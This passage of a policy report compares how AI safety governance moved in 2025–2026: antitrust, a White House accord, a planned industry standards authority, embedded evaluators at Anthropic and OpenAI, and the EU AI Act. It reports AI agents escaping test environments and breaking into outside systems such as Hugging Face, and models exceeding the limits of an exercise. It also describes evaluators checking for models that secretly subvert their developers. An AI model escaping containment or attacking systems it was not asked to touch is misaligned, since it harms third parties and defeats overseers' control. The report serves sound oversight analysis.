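There is little evidence that antitrust law has caused delays. Felstead and ICLE both cite the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, which covered only released models. Felstead suggests that the companies may have feared regulators, but developers also have commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model from a rival. ICLE also cites the effort by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to catch companies that copy their models. The three were reportedly unsure what they could lawfully share, which may have limited their cooperation, but they went ahead.

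There is no public account of antitrust law stopping an AI safety study, or of how many months legal review delayed one. The closest example is the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. The Forum's lawyers worked on it for a year, but antitrust was only one of their concerns, and the agreement covers warnings between companies, not joint research.

The dates are also evidence that the missing guidelines were not a major obstacle. After the agencies withdrew the guidelines, the forum's members signed their agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. The forum did most of its legal work while the guidelines were still in force.

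Antitrust law may still have had an effect. As ICLE says, the damage would mostly be projects that companies narrowed, postponed or never started, and companies seldom announce those. But if fear of antitrust law were delaying valuable research, at least one developer would probably have described the project and asked for a business review. There is no public sign that any has, and the only exemption developers are known to have sought in 2026 was for a slowdown.

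Antitrust law therefore does little to explain slow progress in joint safety research, but it explains much better why there is no binding pact to slow development. The agencies could help the research with little effort by updating their guidance to state that sharing vulnerabilities, running tests together and publishing joint studies are normally lawful. They could base much of the new guidance on the 2014 statement. It might save the next group of companies some of the time the forum's lawyers needed.

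A coordinated slowdown probably needs legislation. Felstead points out that if a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, obeying it would plainly not be a conspiracy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development. It also describes steps that Anthropic has taken by itself in the meantime. A company could take such steps, or comply with such a law, without an agreement with its competitors.

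## The White House accord and the planned industry standards authority

Competing developers can usually agree on common safety tests and let outsiders check their work without breaking antitrust law. Two such projects took shape in September 2026. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Six companies, including those three, also signed an accord with President Trump, promising to monitor their models and bring in outside auditors.

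The accord and the plan for a standards authority followed a summer in which AI agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July and, according to ITPro, hacked an Australian government website in a separate case. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems, and Meta also disclosed a testing incident. During a British government test that began on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another laboratory sometimes went beyond the limits of the exercise. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 incidents by the state attorney general's count.

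### A standards body without a government behind it

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the standards body in July 2026. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a body that the US government would back and AI companies would fund, much as brokers fund FINRA. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test frontier models for deception and for dangerous abilities in biology and cyberattacks.

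Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The requirement would apply to foreign and open models too, though Hassabis did not explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to comply. Start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

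The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day. Amodei agreed with its direction but preferred a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models. Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Information reported that by 25 September the three intended to launch the body without the government, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

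That change matters more than the delay. Under Hassabis's second stage, a developer that failed the tests would have lost the US market, which would have made the AI body as hard to avoid as FINRA is for brokers. A private authority can write the same tests, but developers can choose not to join. The authority would then be a consortium with no regulator behind it, closer to Responsible Care than to INPO.

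Meta would probably stay out. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products. Smaller companies have a different objection. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading US laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis's proposal includes a board with a majority of independent experts, which would partly address Gomez's objection, but it is unclear whether the private version will have one.

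*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would mainly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undefined. The companies have also considered letting it test models itself, partly because people in the industry doubt that the government's testing centre has enough money and expertise.

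Common standards would be useful even without enforcement, because the companies' safety frameworks still define danger differently. Testing would cost far more than writing standards. Hassabis expected the authority to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to hire good researchers and pay for computing. Unlike the Health Effects Institute, it would probably have no public money to help it rebut claims that industry had bought its results.

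The companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, to be the authority's chief executive, and have also considered Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser. A news aggregator reported in October that the three companies had formally founded the authority, but none of them appears to have announced it. The authority was most likely still being planned in early December.

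### Four layers of control and no penalties

The accord took less organising because it created no new body. Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. Microsoft and Amazon, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. Zuckerberg may have signed because the accord makes each company responsible for its own controls, which is close to the approach he had been defending.

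*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each of the accord's four layers of control. The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on them with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What it should do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
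| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three and make sure that fixes happen | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Suppose a model in training finds a way onto the internet and starts probing a hospital's network. The controls should raise an alarm and cut the connection. Afterwards, the internal team should check whether the alarm came in time and whether engineers have closed the gap. The auditor should test the repair independently rather than rely on the team's findings. If the engineers have left the gap open because closing it would slow training, the board committee should overrule them.

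The scheme is sensible in principle, but its main weakness is that each company sets the minimum standards for its own controls. An auditor could truthfully report that a company meets an undemanding standard. The standards authority could solve this by writing common standards and certifying auditors, but the companies have promised to hire their auditors by 31 December, possibly before the authority exists.

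The December dates also leave out the most important step, which is completing the audits. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company could meet every date without an auditor having examined a single model. The promise about the board is even weaker, because the companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA.

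Companies face no fine under the accord for missing a deadline. A company that falsely claimed to comply might be in legal trouble for deceiving customers, but falling behind would break no law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Amodei called it only "a start". The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but this threat was weak because Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" two weeks earlier.

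The task force may apply some informal pressure. Its vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had called the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging". Ferguson's attendance at the December meeting suggests he has little objection to competitors agreeing on when to hire auditors.

### METR inside Anthropic

The first outside evaluators were working inside a developer well before the December meeting. Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators on 12 September, 17 days before the accord, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day. Anthropic would probably have kept its promise without the accord.

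Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, now had a team inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. An evaluator can examine this material privately and publish its conclusions.

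Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to tools broadly comparable to those used by Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval. Anthropic may remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

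METR is the only evaluator with employee-level access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, and in October Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face.

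METR's first report from inside Anthropic, published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This is one of the most important facts a developer can hide, because if AI systems build their successors faster and faster, safety researchers have less time to understand each one. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The uncertainty is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

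The result is more convincing because METR's staff had not expected it. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had predicted a speed-up this year of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Outsiders looking only at released models could also have missed much of the change, because some of the evidence came from models Anthropic kept for internal use.

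METR disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own early warning threshold, a level of acceleration meant to signal that the risks of automated research were growing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading the Risk Report and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had crossed it by November.

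None of the tests described so far has produced a public disagreement like this between a developer and an evaluator it had given access. Readers can't judge who is right, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions targeted information that could speed up other developers. They included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration, so readers have to take METR's word that it found none.

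For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, although three weeks earlier it had announced that it would redact only limited categories. The evaluators could still say that Anthropic had removed something and whether their conclusions depended on it. METR staff had been working on the investigation for several months, so they may have started under older terms. METR's next report should show whether the narrower rules apply in practice.

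### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI took longer and offered less access. On 16 November, about two months after Altman's pledge, it named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and METR already knew its systems. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model.

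| Assessor | What it examines | Main access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts, monitoring records | Findings, after redactions |
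| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models with their private reasoning, selected tests, safety documents | One report, on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Models and systems used in training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These subjects are useful. Apollo, for example, will ask whether training rewarded subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. The accord's other controls would have the most difficulty catching a model that hides its aims.

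The assessors will also have much more time than OpenAI gave the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Those three researchers had six days on site, or 18 working days between them, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose output was often wrong or hard to understand. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, or roughly 500 working days in total if all of them work full-time.

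Apollo's terms show how a company can limit an inspector without forbidding a conclusion. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. OpenAI also chooses which employees the assessors can speak to freely. If anyone else approaches them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. But OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

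Transluce accepted different conditions for a six-week pilot starting in early December. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and equipment. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot's access is not comparable to employee-level access. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce can't publish results about it, so the public may learn least about OpenAI's newest systems. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete report, which is roughly what the accord's fourth layer is for.

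Critics made the same point about the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR proposed in October.

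OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. Justified or not, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with the assessors.

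OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In September the company had also published its own principles for outside assessment. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), they include time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is normal for security flaws but makes less sense for a finding about how a company makes decisions.

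The critics are right about Altman's pledge, since one of the assessors agrees with them. The accord is easier to meet than the pledge. It calls for an external auditor to assess whether a company's controls work, and Apollo, METR and Transluce will each test some of OpenAI's controls. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An outsider who could read internal messages could check this much better than one who relies on documents the company selects.

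### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord resembles two earlier sets of voluntary pledges. In one, seven companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, including testing models before release, protecting model weights (the files needed to run a model) from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

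*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed all 16 companies against specific criteria drawn from the commitments, giving credit only for behaviour they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on model weight security, averaging 17 percent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

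A company that scored zero may still have had good security, because companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret and the method could not credit secret work. But the low scores show how little the public can verify when a pledge includes no duty to report. The accord has the same gap, because its fourth layer sends the auditor's findings to a board committee and not to the public.

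In the second set of pledges, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish safety frameworks by a summit in Paris the following February. They were to set limits beyond which they considered a risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those limits. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their frameworks in the days before the Paris meeting, and xAI released a draft. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025.

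The deadline probably helped, given how many frameworks appeared just before it. But the companies that missed it suffered no penalty. Elon Musk's xAI promised to finish its framework within three months and took about six. The frameworks also did not guarantee that companies would report on each new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish details of its safety testing until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while the company said it was honouring them.

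All six companies that signed the accord have published frameworks, so most will probably have an auditor under contract by 31 December or soon after. Anthropic and OpenAI already have evaluators at work. Hiring an auditor, like publishing a framework, is a single step that journalists can easily check. They will find it much harder to tell whether the auditor gets enough access and whether the company fixes what the auditor finds. The earlier pledges give little reason for confidence on either question, and the differences between Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's suggest that companies will interpret the same promise very differently.

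### The four measurements

In the accord's third row, METR's investigation at Anthropic had been under way for months when the report appeared, so it can't be credited entirely to the accord. Counting from Amodei's pledge instead would make the interval 54 days.

| Measurement | Standards Authority for Frontier AI | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| From proposal to founding or adoption | Proposed in July 2026; apparently not yet founded about 5 months later | No firm date for the first proposal; signed on 29 September 2026, about 2 months after the Hugging Face attack |
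| From there to working staff, money or legal force | Not yet reached; the companies were considering candidates for chief executive in September | 16 days to the announcement of METR's access at Anthropic; 48 days to OpenAI's agreements; no legal force |
| From founding or adoption to the first research output | None so far | 29 September to 5 November 2026: 37 days to METR's report on Anthropic |
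| From that output to companies being bound by it or acting on it | None so far; powers of enforcement undefined | No duty to act on an evaluator's findings and no dated decision based on METR's report; the first deadlines fall on 31 December 2026 |

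## The European Union's AI Act

Under the AI Act, the European Union can fine a developer, including a foreign one, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whereas companies that break the White House accord pay no fine. The EU needed more than five years from the first proposal to reach rules it could enforce against the most advanced models, although independent experts wrote the most detailed part of those rules in less than a year.

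### From proposal to enforcement

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, adopted it in June 2024. The Act takes effect in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
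| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Most duties on high-risk systems apply, 16 months later than planned |

About 63 months passed between the proposal and enforcement against general-purpose models. Lawmakers spent the first 39 making the law, about as long as OSHA took on average to turn a proposed workplace standard into a final one. They chose to make the other 24 a waiting period. Companies had a year to prepare for their duties, then another year in which the Commission could discuss compliance with them but could not fine them.

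The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Commission's first draft sorted AI systems by risk, based largely on what people used them for. The draft banned some uses and attached duties to others, such as hiring. That works for software with one purpose, but a large language model can screen job applicants, write poems and help plan a cyberattack. Its developer can't know in advance what every customer will do with it.

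ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal. National governments had already been discussing how to close the proposal's gap on general-purpose systems, and ChatGPT made this politically urgent. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for duties on the models themselves, and the final Act has a separate chapter on these models.

The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has it if training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. A common rule of thumb for the number of operations is

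$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the model, and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.5 trillion tokens comes to about $1.02\times10^{25}$, just over the line. In 2025 the threshold covered 5 to 15 companies worldwide, by the estimate in the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.

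Lawmakers therefore fitted a new technology into a bill written before most people had heard of it, partly by keeping the duties general. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that developers had to assess and reduce systemic risks but that it was unclear what this meant in practice. The details come from a code of practice for general-purpose models and from technical standards, which so far deal only with high-risk systems. Officials can update both without amending the Act.

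### Thirteen experts and a deadline

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. On 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force, it invited people to help draft the code of practice, which was due in May 2025. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the Commission, and a public consultation drew almost 430 submissions.

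Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that thirteen independent experts wrote the code. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late but 23 days before the duties applied.

The experts took comments from everyone but did not need everyone's agreement. Developers of general-purpose models made up only about 4 percent of the participants, according to an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The article argued that the companies had too small a role, since they would have to follow the code and knew the technology best. But the companies also had their own workshops with the experts, so the 4 percent probably understates their influence.

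The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is by far the longest, with 10 of the 12 commitments, and applies only to models with systemic risk. Before releasing such a model, a developer must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It must also leave a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something.

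If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. This goes further than any disclosure rule because a bad result can stop a release. But the developer decides what risk is acceptable. CSET points out that setting the tiers in advance keeps a company from adjusting its tolerance to suit a particular release. A company may still revise its framework, though it must explain the change and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days.

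The company should also give the AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on sale. The report contains the reasons for releasing the model, all the important test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a general description of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months. Only national security law can justify redactions. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends the most important parts immediately.

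Serious incidents have their own deadlines. A company must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, within 10 for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model has broken into another company's network. It has to report by 6 March and send updates at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 1 May, its final report, including an analysis of the cause, is due by 30 June.

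Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that have signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's main developers, are not on the list.

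The main benefit of signing the code is a simpler way to show compliance with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) adds that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information. Under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and only harmonised standards can create a legal presumption. CSET therefore overstated the benefit when it wrote in 2025 that regulators would presume signatories to be complying.

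### Standards by consensus

A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. For AI those bodies are CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards organisations. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the text. The national members then comment on it in the enquiry stage and normally hold a formal vote before publication. Afterwards the Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

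The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it, and also missed the August deadline that the Commission set in June 2025. In October 2025 they decided to skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well and save any comments for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called this measure exceptional and temporary.

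They also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. The first standard, which covers how a company manages the quality of its AI systems, became usable on 14 October 2026, 41 months after the Commission's request. The other standards were still unfinished at that point.

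The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards bodies' limited resources, gaps between existing international standards and the Act's requirements, and the need for consensus among an unusually large and varied committee. Such a committee may well favour companies, which can more easily afford to send experts to years of meetings than charities can. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed questions about the range of experts on JTC 21 and the secrecy of its work. The ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for improvements in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), published on 27 November. But evidence that companies had too much influence over the standards would not prove that they deliberately delayed them.

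The missing standards gave lawmakers a reason to postpone the duties. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. Duties on systems used for purposes such as recruitment and credit scoring were postponed to 2 December 2027, and those on AI in products such as medical devices and toys to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready.

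National governments were late as well. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be the contact point for market supervision, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). None of this delayed the duties on general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for them and was relying on the code instead.

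### What the AI Office holds and what researchers can use

On paper, the code gives the AI Office more information about frontier models than any other arrangement described so far gives a regulator. The AI Office is entitled to see model reports nearly unredacted, unlike readers of METR's report on Anthropic, but it must keep the commercial secrets in them confidential.

| Evidence under the code | Who receives it | What the public gets |
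|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | AI Office, unredacted | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | AI Office, with redactions only for national security | A summary on the same condition |
| Serious incident reports | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | No duty to publish |
| Outside evaluators' tests after release | The evaluators, who may share results with the developer | Whatever the evaluators choose to publish |

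CSET criticised the limits on publication because they make it hard for outsiders to examine a company's safety work. A biologist needs the method and the results to judge whether a test for weapons-related knowledge was any good. A summary saying that the company judged the risk acceptable doesn't help the biologist do this, even if the AI Office has the full document.

The last row of the table is the most promising for researchers. After a release, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on sale, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' written reasoning where available. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules on security and disclosure, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. The United States has no comparable arrangement. Apollo,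 METR and Transluce all had to negotiate their terms with OpenAI.

However, a developer does not have to provide this access for a model it can show is about as safe as an existing one, or safer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that the code does not explain what "appropriate" access means in practice, and that outside evaluators typically get limited access, technical information and time. With too little access, they can miss dangerous abilities or overestimate them. So far, no known published study clearly owes its access to the code.

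The AI Office can also commission research. The European Commission says the office has invited bids for technical work on AI safety, including tests of AI agents. No results appear to be public. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts first met around July 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force. The panel can alert the office to systemic risks, and an alert can lead to a formal evaluation of a model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser.

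In November the office briefed the Act's advisory forum on models' capabilities, recent incidents and the automation of AI research. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the meeting but reports no new findings. The office does not appear to have published an evaluation of any named frontier model. Britain's institute, which has no power to demand anything, published its first test results within seven months of its launch.

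Staffing may explain the difference more than law does. The British institute hired researchers to test models, whereas the AI Office has spent much of its time preparing the code and the rules. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the most advanced models as small, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

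### The first enforcement

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office relied on what the European Commission (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues. Developers sent information to the office and discussed with its officials how to improve their assessments and safeguards. The dialogues may have changed how companies work, but the Commission has given no specific examples.

Since 2 August 2026 the office has had stronger powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly (with access to its source code if necessary), and require changes, including withdrawal from the market. The largest fine is 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. If a developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise binding, so a safety finding could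 lead directly to changes in what a company does.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One law firm's account gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on the 26th in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues.

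The summer's hacking incidents were an early test of the new powers. Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before the public found out, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. Both could be right about what they knew at the time, because a confidential warning to the Commission would not have reached a member of the Parliament, let alone an outside researcher.

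dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies and several Chinese ones. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. If the Commission published the answers, even in part, they could help researchers studying how agents escape from test environments.

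Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The case could be difficult, because the Act exempts some research activities and the incidents happened during testing. The Commission might argue that the companies had failed to properly assess the risks of their internal research. No fine or forced withdrawal of a general-purpose model has come to light.

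Even a successful case would depend heavily on information from the companies. An open letter to EU leaders, backed by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about test results and computing power for itself.

### Is law too slow?

The Act is easy to criticize as slow. The Frontier Model Forum had a director and funding within three months of its launch, while the EU took 63 months to go from proposing the Act to being able to fine a frontier developer. During that time, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems just before the EU could enforce its rules. Christoph raises another concern, that the rules could produce paperwork that satisfies the law without providing useful safety information.

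Defenders of the Act can reply that developing standards by consensus, with heavy industry involvement, caused much of the delay, and that experts wrote the code in under a year once the law set a deadline. Late standards help to explain why the high-risk duties slipped by 16 months, but they can't explain the 63 months for frontier models, whose rules didn't depend on standards. Negotiations and the two years' notice that lawmakers gave the companies took up that time.

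The reply is stronger on the code, but a deadline alone does not explain the code's speed, because the standards bodies had deadlines too. The code's drafters could settle disagreements themselves, while JTC 21 had to find a compromise. Without a code, developers would also still have had to comply from August 2025, with less idea of how, and the Commission could have imposed its own common rules. When the standards were late, lawmakers postponed the duties, so a company that disliked the high-risk rules had little reason to help finish the standards quickly.

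The experts who drafted the code could also build on the safety frameworks that several developers had published after the Seoul summit. They would probably have needed longer without this voluntary work. The code turned the companies' practice into a detailed routine and gave a regulator the right to read the results. Without the Act, Google or OpenAI could have dropped its framework at any time.

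How fast the Act appears also depends on the starting date. In June 2023, the Parliament voted for duties on the models behind systems like ChatGPT, and such duties took effect less than 26 months later. That is slow by the standards of AI, but only a few months longer than the Frontier Model Forum's members took to sign an agreement on sharing information after the forum's launch.

### The four measurements

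Of the Act's provisions, the table covers only the rules on general-purpose models. The first two rows start from the original 2021 proposal, although it did not yet contain those rules.

| Measurement | AI Act | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| From proposal to founding or adoption | April 2021 to June 2024: about 38 months | Call for participants on 30 July 2024 to publication on 10 July 2025: just over 11 months | Request in May 2023 to the first standard in July 2026: about 38 months |
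| From there to working staff, money or legal force | Nearly 14 months to binding duties; nearly 26 months to enforcement | 23 days until the duties it explains applied; nearly 13 months until the Commission could enforce them | 3 months to legal recognition of the first standard; the others are unfinished |
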